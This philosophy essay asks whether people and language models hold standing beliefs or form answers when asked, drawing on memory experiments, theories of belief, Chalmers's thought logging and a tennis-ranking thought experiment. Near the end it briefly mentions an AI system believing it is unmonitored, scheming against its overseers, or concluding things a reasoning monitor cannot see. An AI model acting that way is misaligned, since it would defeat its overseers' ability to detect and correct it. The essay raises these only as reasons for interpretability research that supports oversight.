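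In *The effects of integrated knowledge on fact retrieval and consistency judgments*, Reder and Ross found a way to tell whether people recall an answer or form it when asked. In their experiment, 33 people learned facts about invented characters until they could recall at least 90 per cent of them. They might learn, for instance, that James checked the Amtrak schedule, arrived on time at Grand Central Station and watched the trains from the platform. They later judged whether sentences they had never studied, such as "James bought a ticket for the train", were consistent with what they knew.

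The more facts people had learned about a character and trains, the faster they accepted a new sentence about that character and trains. We would expect this if they were looking for anything that supported the sentence, since more facts offer more support. But extra facts slowed them down when they had to say whether they had studied the exact sentence and the false sentences were on the same topics as the true ones. Psychologists call this slowing the "fan effect". The usual explanation is that related facts compete for activation in memory, so each takes longer to retrieve.

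When the false sentences were on unrelated topics, the number of related facts made no difference to how fast people recognised a sentence. Reder and Ross think that people were then partly judging plausibility, although they had been asked to recognise sentences. Judging plausibility was enough to get the answers right, because a sentence about trains could only be true if the person had learned about James and trains. It also helps to explain why experts are not slower than novices, although the fan effect alone would suggest that they should be. Outside the laboratory, people seldom need to separate what they were told from what obviously follows from it.

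Average response times in all these conditions were between about two and three seconds, so a single answer that takes two and a half seconds could come from either process. The evidence for telling them apart is how the average time over many trials changes when the experimenter adds related facts. These averages cannot show how a particular person reached a particular answer.

Durgunoglu and Jehng looked for a similar contrast with a longer text. They gave 110 students a passage of about 1,300 words on the Phoenicians. Students from the same pool had scored about 1 out of 10 on this subject in a pilot test. The passage said that the Phoenicians traded by sea, had many kinds of ship, had access to forests and worked wood well, but it did not say that they were expert shipbuilders. Half the students judged whether they had studied each test sentence, and the other half judged whether it was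 true. The organisation of the passage tended to affect recognition but not judgments of truth. Results for sentences that students had to infer depended on how much relevant information the passage contained and what kind of inference the sentence required.

Singer and Remillard (2004) warn that even if people do equally well on stated and implied sentences, it doesn't follow that memory contains both. A reader may briefly think of an implied idea while reading but not store it, or may judge the test sentence by its plausibility.

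Asking people how they got an answer is not a reliable way to tell whether they recalled it or formed it when asked. In an experiment Reder and Frank Ritter published in 1992, people saw arithmetic problems and quickly chose whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve it, and 20 seconds if they chose to calculate it. Their choices were usually right, so people have some sense of what they know before they produce it. But that sense seems to come from a partial match between the problem and one they have seen before, rather than from early access to the answer. Spehn and Reder (2000) add that people mostly choose between such strategies without being aware of it. This is another reason to doubt Frise's filter, which depends partly on people's sense of what they believed before.

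These experiments support Audi on one point, since they show that people can form an answer on the spot as fast as they can retrieve one, and sometimes faster. But a defender of tacit belief can accept all of the results. Field, for example, never claimed that memory contains a sentence about James buying a ticket. He would ask whether the sentence follows obviously enough from the stored facts to count as already believed, and we can't learn from response times how obvious it has to be. In this case the sentence doesn't strictly follow, since James may have been at the station to meet a friend, so someone who accepts it as plausible may only think it likely.

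### Orderings that people complete for themselves

Orderings avoid this problem because the untaught answers follow with certainty from the taught ones. Suppose someone learns that Ann is older than Beth, Beth is older than Carol, and Carol is older than Dora. These three sentences determine the order of all six pairs. In 1972 the psychologist George Potts used orderings like this and found that people did better on the distant pairs, which they could have inferred, than on the adjacent pairs that established the order.

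People are quicker and more accurate when the two items are further apart in the order, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. Von Hecker et al. (2023), in *Mental representation of equivalence and order*, call it one of the most robust and most often replicated effects in experimental psychology, and cite studies from 1965 to 2020.

The effect is hard to explain if people derive untaught answers by linking the taught ones together. Suppose it takes time *r* to retrieve a taught sentence and time *c* to combine two of them. The question about Beth and Carol should take *r*, the one about Ann and Carol 2*r* + *c*, and the one about Ann and Dora 3*r* + 2*c*. Even if people could retrieve all three sentences at once, combining them would still add time. Each extra link also adds a chance of error. If people linked the sentences this way, they would be slowest and least accurate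 on Ann and Dora, but they do better on that pair than on the pairs they were taught.

Part of the advantage might come from the ends of the list. Ann is never the younger of a pair and Dora is never the older, so a person could answer questions about them without knowing the rest of the order. Longer lists allow comparisons that leave out the end items, and people still do better on the second item against the fifth than on the second against the fourth. Alternatively, people might work out the distant pairs while learning and store those answers. That would explain why they can answer quickly, but not why they answer faster than on the pairs they practised.

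A better explanation is that people combine the sentences into a single ordering as they learn. Von Hecker and Klauer (2021), in *Are Rank Orders Mentally Represented by Spatial Arrays?*, argue that people reason about such orderings spatially, as if they had placed the items along a line. It is easier to see which of two points is further left when they are far apart. The same pattern appears with numbers. People choose the larger of 3 and 9 faster than the larger of 3 and 4, although they are sure of both answers.

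Experiments with two separate lists are even harder to explain by chaining. People and monkeys who have learned a five-item list and a nine-item list can choose between an item from one and an item from the other, mostly by how far along its own list each item comes. No chain of taught pairs connects the two lists, so their choices cannot come from chaining.

People are sometimes faster with adjacent items. When they judge whether three numbers are in order, they can be faster with 1–2–3 than with 1–3–5. Devlin, Moeller and colleagues (2025), in *The presence of the reverse distance effect*, note growing evidence that this reversal is inconsistent, and find that it depends on how familiar the sequences are. This makes sense if people recognise 1–2–3 as a string they have seen many times. People can therefore be faster to give a well-practised answer in one task and an untaught one in another.

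If beliefs are like maps, people who have learned Ann's and Dora's places in a single ordering already believe that Ann is older. But people might instead store a rough value for each item, such as "old" for Ann and "young" for Dora, and compare the two only when someone asks. This simpler kind of memory could produce the same response times, since values that are far apart would also be easier to compare.

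Experiments with pigeons show that such a mechanism may be very simple. Pigeons trained to peck picture A rather than B, B rather than C, C rather than D, and D rather than E choose B over D without further training. The researchers who found this suggested that a picture gains value from appearing beside one that is rewarded more often, so B benefits from its association with A. A pigeon could then choose correctly without representing any order. Few people would conclude from this that humans learn orderings the same way, but it shows that a correct answer on an untaught pair does not require a stored belief about that pair.

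If people store only separate values, Audi could say that they are merely disposed to believe that Ann is older than Dora until they compare the two. If they store a line, he could still say that the belief begins when they read the answer off it. Someone who thinks of beliefs as maps would reply that reading an answer off a map is how a person brings a standing belief to mind. The two could agree on every response time and still disagree about whether the person already had the belief.

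## What each theory of belief says about language models

Whether someone already believed that Ann is older than Dora depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have several theories of belief, and these also have different implications for language models. The distinction between a standing belief and a disposition to believe is sharp in some theories and a matter of degree in others.

### Beliefs as stored sentences

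According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, people think in an inner code that has words and grammar, much as English does. On this view, to believe that tigers have stripes is to have an inner sentence with that content and use it as a belief, for instance as a premise in reasoning. Hoping that tigers have stripes would involve the same sentence in a different role. Philosophers often picture the sentences a person believes as the contents of a "belief box".

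Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory of this kind, but they think the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, which need not agree, rather than in a single box. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On their view, he could hold all three beliefs because his mind did not keep them all in one fragment.

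On this theory, people believe only what they have stored, not what they could infer from it but haven't yet. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, and has never thought about the number 127, does not yet believe that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can settle such cases, because inference normally takes longer than retrieval. They allow for exceptions, since a person may take longer to recall the password for a website they rarely visit than to infer that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. Reder's experiments suggest that the exceptions are common, since people often judged a sentence they had never studied as fast as they recognised one they had.

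In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects that there are far too many candidates for storage. Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She would also agree that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, about four bottles in the usual place, and so on. If such descriptions vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten options for each, there are 10⁹ of them. Storing even one per cent would require ten million inner sentences.

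The usual reply is that Cynthia has stored a few core beliefs and tacitly believes whatever she can swiftly derive from them. Schwitzgebel thinks this counts too many propositions as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows the rule can swiftly derive that 112 is not (1 + 1 + 2 = 4). Few people believed this before they did the sum. They had only a disposition to believe it, so the distinction between core and tacit beliefs is not Audi's distinction between beliefs and dispositions to believe. Every proposition also follows in a few steps from a contradiction, so by this test Lewis may have tacitly believed everything, because his beliefs about Nassau Street were contradictory.

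Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could instead say that Cynthia doesn't believe there are fewer than a hundred bottles until she thinks about it. That sounds wrong, but they already accept that a serious representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and they would rather follow cognitive science than ordinary speech. Schwitzgebel's deeper complaint is that cognitive science offers no evidence of a sharp division. Cynthia might answer a question about beer faster than one about Lucky Lager just because the words are easier to process.

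On this theory, a language model's stored answers are standing beliefs, and its computed answers are ones it was only disposed to believe. But it's hard to say what would count as a stored sentence in a network. Training adjusts billions of weights together and need not produce a separate item for each fact. If there is no such item for the capital of France, a strict follower of Fodor should conclude that the model has no belief about it, however reliably the model outputs "Paris".

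The response-time test doesn't work for language models either. A single pass runs through the same layers whether the network is retrieving "Paris" or adding 245 and 382, so the two answers take about the same time. Long written reasoning is also an unreliable sign that the model had no stored answer, since a model trained to reason before answering may write several lines about a fact it could have given at once.

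### Beliefs as stored maps

Moore and Botterill (2023) are also representationalists, but in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* they think philosophers have paid too much attention to sentences. People can reason from their beliefs about what a friend's face looks like or what coffee smells like without being able to put those beliefs fully into words, and other beliefs may be like maps.

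A map of fifty towns shows the relative positions of all 1,225 pairs of towns. Someone who remembers the map may never have considered any of these pairs, but if the map is what they believe, they already believe that one town is north of another. Cynthia's many beliefs about beer are also less of a problem, since one detailed picture of her refrigerator could account for a large share of them.

It is hard to say which of a map's consequences people believe, and Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations*, sees no clear place to draw the line. Three towns on a map form a triangle, whose angles add up to 180 degrees, but a person who has never learned geometry does not believe that they do. Distinguishing what the map shows, such as directions, from what it merely implies, such as the sum of the angles, does not solve the problem. The map also shows which of the fifty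 towns is furthest from its nearest neighbour, but few people would say that someone believed the answer before measuring, which could take an hour with a ruler. With map-like storage, many unconsidered facts therefore count as standing beliefs, but for the rest it again matters how much work the answer takes.

For language models, this version of representationalism is more promising than Fodor's. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) cites strong evidence that models represent spatial relations and colours. Suppose a network's weights give each French city something like a position. The model could then have a standing belief that Lyon is east of Bordeaux even if no training text compared the two. A sceptic could reply that the weights hold only the two positions and that the model forms the belief by comparing them. This is the same dispute as that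 over Ann and Dora.

It also matters whether the map is in the weights. Researchers have decoded the state of the board from the activations of a model that plays Othello. That map describes one game and exists only while the model is processing it, so if it is a belief at all, it is an occurrent one.

### Beliefs as patterns of dispositions

Dispositionalists do not think belief requires a stored item. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel compares a belief to a personality trait such as being hot-tempered. Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of things people expect a believer to do, feel and infer. A person has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

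Some people have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when talking about a man. Someone predicting which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar could say that she believes the rule, but someone wondering whether she will make mistakes in Madrid should not. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between" believing, and he thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing further to discover about whether she believes the rule.

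In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls the general approach "superficialism". It makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface, which for him are actual and potential behaviour, conscious experience, and the inferences and other mental changes that link them. An alien completely different from us inside would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them.

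On this view, the difference between a standing belief and a disposition to believe is one of degree. People who have never considered whether zebras wear overcoats are already disposed to deny it, to be surprised by a counterexample and to draw the right conclusions, so they match almost the whole stereotype. Someone behind closed curtains matches hardly any of the stereotype for believing that it is raining, and may well go out without an umbrella. The belief that 112 is not a multiple of 3 falls in between. A person who knows the rule about digits might read past 112 in a list of multiples of 3 without noticing the error, but would object after a moment's thought. Schwitzgebel accepts Audi's distinction as a real difference with a fuzzy border.

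Representationalists reply that they can explain in-between cases better. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish failing to store a belief from failing to access it. Moore and Botterill apply this distinction to remembering the name of an old university friend, Konstantin. At first the name comes instantly, then only with effort, and forty years later only from a multiple-choice list. They conclude that the name is still in memory but has become harder to reach. They explain other cases by conflicting beliefs. Antonio, for example, is sure there is a higher power when he is in church but not when he is in a debate.

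The explanation is plausible for Konstantin, though a multiple-choice list might also help in other ways, such as by letting someone rule out the names of other friends. The same question arises when a language model picks the right name from a list but cannot produce it unaided. A dispositionalist can say that the model half believes it. A representationalist will ask whether the name is in the weights but hard to retrieve. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, which they cannot do with a brain.

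Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions are the wrong kind of thing to explain behaviour. People told to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both groups have to pick the same cards, but they represent the task differently, and checking for a negation takes extra work. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but this doesn't explain why.

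Schwitzgebel has two answers. First, "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. People can act because they believe something, just as a glass can break because it was fragile. Second, a theory of the machinery behind human belief describes only humans, or creatures built like them, and would rule out belief in aliens or AI systems before anyone had looked at what they do. He doesn't object to studying the machinery, so he can accept the card-sorting result as a finding about how people come to have their dispositions. The two sides then disagree about whether the machinery is part of what belief is.

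Moore and Botterill also argue that a belief by itself doesn't incline a person to do anything in particular. Socrates believed the cup contained hemlock and drank from it. Someone who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. Schwitzgebel says that stereotypes hold only when other things are equal, so a miser who conceals his beer still believes he has some. Moore and Botterill reply that most beliefs have no typical behaviour to make exceptions to. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to dispose people only to say so when asked, if they want to be informative. They call this a "quiz-game" version of dispositionalism.

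Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include more than answers to quiz questions. A person who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would also be puzzled by a plaque marking his deathbed in Paris, and would infer that he did not die in France. But the objection is more serious for a model that deals only in text, since everything it does is a kind of answer. If reliably giving the right answer were enough for belief, it would not matter whether the model had stored the answer or worked it out.

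### Beliefs as interpretations, and as powers to judge

According to interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a creature believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour and surroundings would ascribe to it. Davidson added a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the creature's beliefs are mostly true and coherent. Without that assumption, the interpreter could not begin to work out what the creature's words mean.

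An interpreter has little reason to separate facts that a person remembers from facts they would see immediately, since both explain the person's actions in the same way. The interpreter would treat 112 differently if the person had to stop and count. As in Schwitzgebel's theory, the difference between standing belief and the disposition to believe is one of degree, and it depends on how the person acts rather than on what is stored in memory.

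Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this approach will achieve much with language models, because a model's behaviour is so limited. Economists can use bets to measure people's degrees of belief. Suppose someone announces a probability *x* that a claim is true, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is not. If their real degree of belief is *p*, their expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*², which is greatest when *x* = *p*, so they do best by announcing their real degree of belief. A model cannot collect the money, and there is no clear reason to think it would want to. Even with people, a bet can prompt reasoning, as the question about the months did, so it does not show that the person already had the belief.

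One recent form of dispositionalism avoids the difficulty about Socrates by identifying a belief with the power to judge that something is true. On this view, carrying an umbrella is only an effect of the judgment that it will rain and a wish to stay dry. People can also believe the premises of even the most obvious inference without believing its conclusion. A man may know all Friday morning that it is Friday and that he has a meeting on Friday, but realise only at lunchtime that the meeting is today. Until then he has only a disposition to believe it. Similarly, someone can believe that there are no animals on Mars and that giraffes are animals without yet believing that there are no giraffes on Mars.

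That would restore a sharp line, but the line is hard to apply, because the person who already has the power to judge and the person who acquires it on being asked will both judge correctly a moment later. Schiller's Tom is another problem, since he acts as if he has his keys but would not judge that he has them. Applying the line to a model also requires specifying which outputs are judgments. A model that writes "the Moon is made of cheese" in a children's story is presumably not judging that it is.

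### Whether models have beliefs at all

These theories could all be right about people even if models have no beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and tracking the truth about many things helped them do so. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may keep track of what is true because this improves its predictions.

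Shanahan later gave a more detailed account with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, which lets people discuss what the character believes without ascribing the belief to the network. In one of their examples, a game of twenty questions, the model says it has thought of an object and answers consistently, but if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. There was apparently no object in mind, only a disposition to name one. This example concerns a choice made within a conversation, and the model's knowledge of Paris might be much more settled.

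Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), find that models satisfy several philosophical accounts of what it is to represent the world, but consider it unsettled whether models also have stable enough dispositions to act. Hofweber and colleagues give a quick argument that models have beliefs, using the capital of France as an example. They measure the strength of a model's belief by the probabilities it assigns to the next token. This measure gives a figure for any claim someone puts to the model, including one the model has to work out, so it doesn't show whether the model held the belief before being asked.

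Schwitzgebel thinks that genuine belief involves consciousness, and he expects no agreement soon on whether AI systems are conscious. For practical purposes he proposes "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", which drops that requirement. Roughly, a model believes* a proposition if:

- it consistently asserts it when asked;
- it often brings it up when it is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies it, claims ignorance of it or denies what plainly follows from it;
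- it draws straightforward conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it receives contrary evidence.

Schwitzgebel thought that models passed on widely shared facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. In March 2025, he asked the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Schwitzgebel expected the boundary between what models pass and fail on to move. He recommends ascribing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

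This proposal is stricter than a quiz, because a model must use a proposition when nobody has asked about it. A model that could work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but left 112 in a list of multiples of 3, would fail. But a model that adds reliably would satisfy every condition for 245 + 382 = 627. It would give the total when asked, use it when checking a bill, and reject 628. It would therefore believe* the sum even if it calculated it afresh each time. Belief* separates answers a model uses from those it gives only under questioning, whether the answers are stored or computed. Schwitzgebel, as a superficialist, would not want it to separate stored answers from computed ones.

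### Four conditions for a belief inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein think it is more useful to look inside the model for a representation of truth. This would work like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the network uses to produce its output. Researchers usually look for such a tag with a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

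The *accuracy* condition requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise they could not help explain why the model does so well. A mere disposition to believe can produce accurate tags, because researchers feed each statement into the model before they read its activations. Given "8,241 is greater than 8,214", the model may well work out the answer on the spot, and the tag will be just as correct as if the answer had been stored. Accuracy on a limited set of statements is also weak evidence that the tag is about truth. Some probes that seemed accurate did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not".

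*Coherence* requires the tags to fit together. "Paris is not in France" should get the opposite tag from "Paris is in France", and rewording a sentence should not change its tag. The method must also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A thousand simple facts can be joined in 499,500 pairs, and nobody supposes that a network has stored an entry for each. To be coherent, a network must be able to evaluate new combinations, so this condition requires computed answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a network may evaluate the two halves first and then combine them. This fits the finding that more complex sentences are easier to read at later layers.

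They use *uniformity* to mean that the same way of reading the tags should work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. This would let people discover what a model believes about questions they cannot answer themselves. The tags can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. A network might record its verdict in the same form whether it had retrieved the answer or calculated it, so the more uniform the tags are, the less people can learn from them about where the answer came from.

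The last condition, *use*, requires that the tags affect what the model writes in the way beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers could then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is tagged as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, its original recommendation relied on that proposition.

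This condition is the hardest to meet with a mere disposition to believe. Nobody asked the model whether umbrellas keep people dry, so its reliance on that proposition cannot be a response to the question. A disposition it had not yet exercised could not have affected the answer. But the model may have formed the belief while reading about the rain. In the other example, the model has to choose the cheaper of two record players, priced at 50 and 75 dollars, and relies on 75 being the larger number. It could have stored that comparison or made it when it saw the prices. The experiment would show that the belief was active while the model answered, but not whether the model had it before the prompt.

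Herrmann and Levinstein say that their conditions apply to beliefs at a particular time, and they hesitate to require that beliefs be stable over time. This omission matters for standing beliefs. A person who works out that 245 + 382 = 627 may remember it, and so turn a disposition to believe it into a standing belief. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, and each new conversation starts from the same state unless the developer's software adds notes from earlier ones to the prompt. Without such notes, a model that had to calculate 627 in one conversation will have to calculate it again in the next.

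## Stored facts, computed answers and the problem of endless beliefs

A model's weights are the natural place to look for anything it believes between conversations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) matches the weights with standing beliefs, which he calls dispositional, and activations with occurrent beliefs. He extends this matching to other propositional attitudes, such as wanting or supposing that something is the case.

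The match is not exact. Suppose a user mentions at the start of a long conversation that she is vegetarian. The weights contain nothing about her, but the system keeps the activations from that sentence and can use them when she later asks for a recipe. If she asks about tax in between, the information remains available but unused while the model answers, much like a standing belief, even though it is in the activations. The match also does not provide a list of the propositions that a model believes.

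### A log of everything a system believes

Chalmers would like researchers to produce such a list. He calls the project "thought logging." A second system would take a full description of an AI system's workings and record the AI system's attitudes over time. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move.

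He wants the log to record whole propositions because a list of active concepts would leave out too much. For example, "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. The log also needs to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since a system might represent a war because it believes one has started or because it wants one.

The idea goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to use those facts to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has ever known that much about a person, but researchers can come much closer with a neural network because they can read every number in it and rerun it under different conditions.

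Even a perfect method would run into a problem that Chalmers raises. If a system believes a proposition *p*, it arguably also has a dispositional belief in "*p* or *q*" for every proposition *q*, since "*p* or *q*" is true whenever *p* is. A model that believes that Paris is the capital of France would then also believe that Paris is the capital of France or penguins can fly, along with infinitely many similar statements, so a complete log of its beliefs would be infinite.

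Limiting tacit belief to what follows from stored beliefs in one obvious step avoids the conclusion that people believed Cole's factorisation before he found it. But it still allows endless beliefs, because every "*p* or *q*" follows from *p* in one obvious step.

Even in a tiny world, a single belief entails an enormous number of propositions. Suppose the answers to ten yes-or-no questions fully describe a world, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways it could be. A belief *p* that answers one question leaves 512 of these open and rules out the other 512. A proposition follows from *p* if it is true in all the open cases, and it can be either true or false in each of the others. So 2⁵¹² different propositions follow from *p*, more than 10¹⁵⁴, and each is equivalent to "*p* or *q*" for some *q*.

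A real model accepts only prompts up to a certain length, so the number of sentences anyone could put to it is finite. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to fill in a ten-word *q*, and even if most of them are nonsense, the rest are too many for anyone to read.

Chalmers suggests three ways to narrow the log:

- record only occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments;
- record only the most significant attitudes, on some scale;
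- search or query the system for all attitudes that meet a chosen criterion.

Recording only occurrent attitudes would be the most reliable way to shorten the log, but it would leave out standing beliefs. For example, a log made while a model helped with a recipe would contain nothing about the capital of France.

Ranking beliefs by significance would exclude trivial ones, such as those about penguins. The ranking would need to reflect what the reader wants to know, since a hospital and a chess club would care about different beliefs. But it would not separate stored answers from computed ones, because an answer such as whether two drugs are safe together can be highly significant in either case.

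Querying avoids the need for a complete list, because the system only has to answer for propositions that someone asks about. If the criterion for belief is that the model would affirm the proposition, then every "*p* or *q*" passes, and the model, like a person, may have formed the belief only when asked. A criterion that admitted only beliefs the model already had would need an independent way to identify them.

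### Looking up an answer and working it out

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that Chalmers's notion of a dispositional attitude leaves out the amount and kind of computation needed to make the attitude occurrent. The commenter compared two networks. One has a direct lookup for "*p* or *q*". The other has a lookup only for *p*, so when asked about "*p* or *q*", it retrieves *p* and then applies general machinery for simple logic. Chalmers's log would list "*p* or *q*" as a belief of both networks, omitting a difference that helps to predict what they will do in other situations.

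Two networks that give the same answers should respond differently to a correction if one learned a claim separately and the other derives it. Suppose both say that a library closes at six, and both agree that it closes at six or eight. One learned the second claim separately, perhaps from a notice saying that closing time depends on the season. The other derives it from the first. Someone then tells both networks that the library does not close at six today. The network that learned the "six or eight" claim separately still has reason to accept it, and can conclude that the library closes at eight. The other has lost its only reason for the claim and should draw no conclusion about eight.

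A network can store particular "or" statements like this one, but it must work out nearly all the others, and the same is true of "and" statements. Anyone who holds that each standing belief needs its own stored entry can therefore deny that the model has endless beliefs. On this view, the model has a limited number of beliefs and an ability to apply "or" to them.

### A limit on computing cost

The commenter also considered a repair, which is to log only the dispositional attitudes that take less than a certain amount of computation to make occurrent. We would choose the limit to suit the purpose. This resembles Dennett's requirement that a person be able to derive a tacit belief quickly, except that it limits computation instead of time.

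How difficult an answer is for a model to produce is hard to define. The total amount of arithmetic does not measure this, since every pass runs through the same layers. Researchers would have to count something more specific, such as how many parts of the network the answer depends on, or how many lines of reasoning the model must write first.

Suppose they find a good measure, on which retrieving a familiar fact takes 10 units of processing and applying "or" to it takes 2 more. Retrieving an obscure fact, which appeared only a few times in training, takes 15. A limit of 11 excludes the "or" statements, but it also excludes the obscure fact, which the model has stored. Raising the limit to 15 admits the obscure fact, along with every short "or" statement based on a familiar one. No limit separates all the stored answers from all the computed ones. A limit does make the log finite, since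 a longer *q* takes more processing, but the log could still be far too long to read.

The repair could still be useful for other purposes. A company that monitors a model's written reasoning might want to know what the model can conclude without writing anything down, and could set the limit at a single pass. The answers within that limit form a well-defined and important category, though it includes both stored and computed answers.

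The commenter was unenthusiastic about the repair for a different reason. Once we are measuring computation, it is unclear what we gain by talking about dispositional attitudes as well as describing the network's circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out particular jobs. A description of the circuits can include a lookup for *p* and none for "*p* or *q*", so the problem of endless beliefs doesn't arise.

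The best reply is that people need answers about propositions. Someone overseeing an AI system may want to know whether it believes that nobody is monitoring it, and they can learn this from a circuit diagram only after somebody has worked out what the circuits represent. Another participant in the same discussion thought Chalmers had raised an important problem, because it isn't clear how a description of circuits relates to the claims people want to rule out, such as that a system is scheming against them.

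Chalmers accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes. But he thinks the algorithmic account may be too hard for people to understand, won't give the system's reasons, and may leave out what different systems have in common. He thinks the two kinds of explanation can coexist.

This is a good reason to keep propositions in the log, but it doesn't justify treating retrieved and derived answers alike. Chalmers also proposes "mechanism logging", which could separate them by recording the internal mechanism behind each attitude. The entry "the library closes at six or eight" could then carry a note on whether the network retrieved it directly or derived it from another entry, and the log would distinguish the commenter's two networks. This solution doesn't cover every case, because some answers are neither retrieved nor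 derived from something retrieved.

### Three networks with the same ranking

Suppose three small networks have each learned the order of 100 tennis players, from strongest to weakest. The players form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, and all three networks correctly identify the stronger player in every pair.

Network A has a separate entry for each of the 4,950 comparisons and looks each one up directly. Network B stores only the 99 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and links them into chains to work out the rest. Comparing Ines, who is 12th, with Noor, who is 57th, takes 45 links. The average pair takes about 34, and comparing the strongest player with the weakest takes all 99.

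Network C stores one number for each player and compares two players by subtracting one number from the other. If Ines has 0.91 and Noor has 0.44, Ines's number minus Noor's is positive, so Ines ranks higher. The numbers are values that training set to give the right answers, not points that the players have won.

Now suppose that Vera climbs from 80th place to 20th, passing 60 players.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
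|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 4,950 comparisons | 99 comparisons | 100 numbers |
| How it compares Ines with Noor | One lookup | A chain of 45 links | Two lookups and a subtraction |
| What must change when Vera climbs | 60 comparisons | Three links | One number |
| Answers lost if one stored item is erased | 1 | Between 99 and 2,500 | 99 |

In A, every comparison between Vera and a player she has passed must be reversed. In B, she must be taken out of one place in the chain and put into another. This removes her links to the players on either side of her and the link between the players who were 19th and 20th. Three new links then close the gap she left and connect her to her new neighbours. In C, her number only has to rise to a value between those of the players who were 19th and 20th. (If C stored places in the ranking, such as 20 and 80, the 60 players she passed would need new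 numbers too.)

The networks also break in different ways. Erasing one of A's comparisons leaves it unable to answer one question. Erasing B's link between the 50th and 51st players cuts the chain in half, so it can't compare any of the top 50 with any of the bottom 50 (2,500 pairs). If C loses Ines's number, it can't compare her with any of the other 99 players but can still rank everyone else.

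The networks differ most when they receive incomplete news. Suppose each network still has the rankings from before Vera's climb, and someone tells it only that she now ranks above Noor. If A changes just that entry, its answers become circular: Vera is above Noor, Noor is above the player in 58th place, and that player is still above Vera. If B only adds a link from Vera to Noor, it also gets a loop and can reach either player from the other. C cannot represent a circular ranking. It could raise Vera's number to just above Noor's, which would also move Vera above the 22 players between them, or lower Noor's number to just below Vera's, which would move Noor below those 22 players. Both changes fit the news, but they lead to different answers about the players in between.

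Nobody could tell the networks apart by their answers until the news arrives. Predicting how they would respond to the news would require knowing what each had stored.

### A comparison nobody has asked about

Suppose nobody has ever asked the networks about Ines and Noor. The four tests of belief that philosophers have applied to people give different results on whether the networks already believe that Ines ranks higher.

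If belief only requires agreeing when asked, all three networks believe it. The commenter complained about this result because it doesn't depend on anything in the table.

If belief extends to what follows obviously from what is stored, A stores the comparison itself and C can compute it with one subtraction. For B, it depends on how many links count as obvious. If the limit is ten links, B believes 945 of the 4,950 comparisons, or about 19 per cent. It believes that Ines, in 12th place, ranks above the player in 22nd, and that this player ranks above the one in 32nd, but not that Ines ranks above the player in 32nd. This is odd, but any limit on chain length will produce similar cases.

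If a belief must already help to explain something the network does, even network A fails, because its entry for Ines and Noor has never affected anything. The same is true of the American's belief about a church in Nice. If the belief only has to be able to explain a future answer, all three networks pass again.

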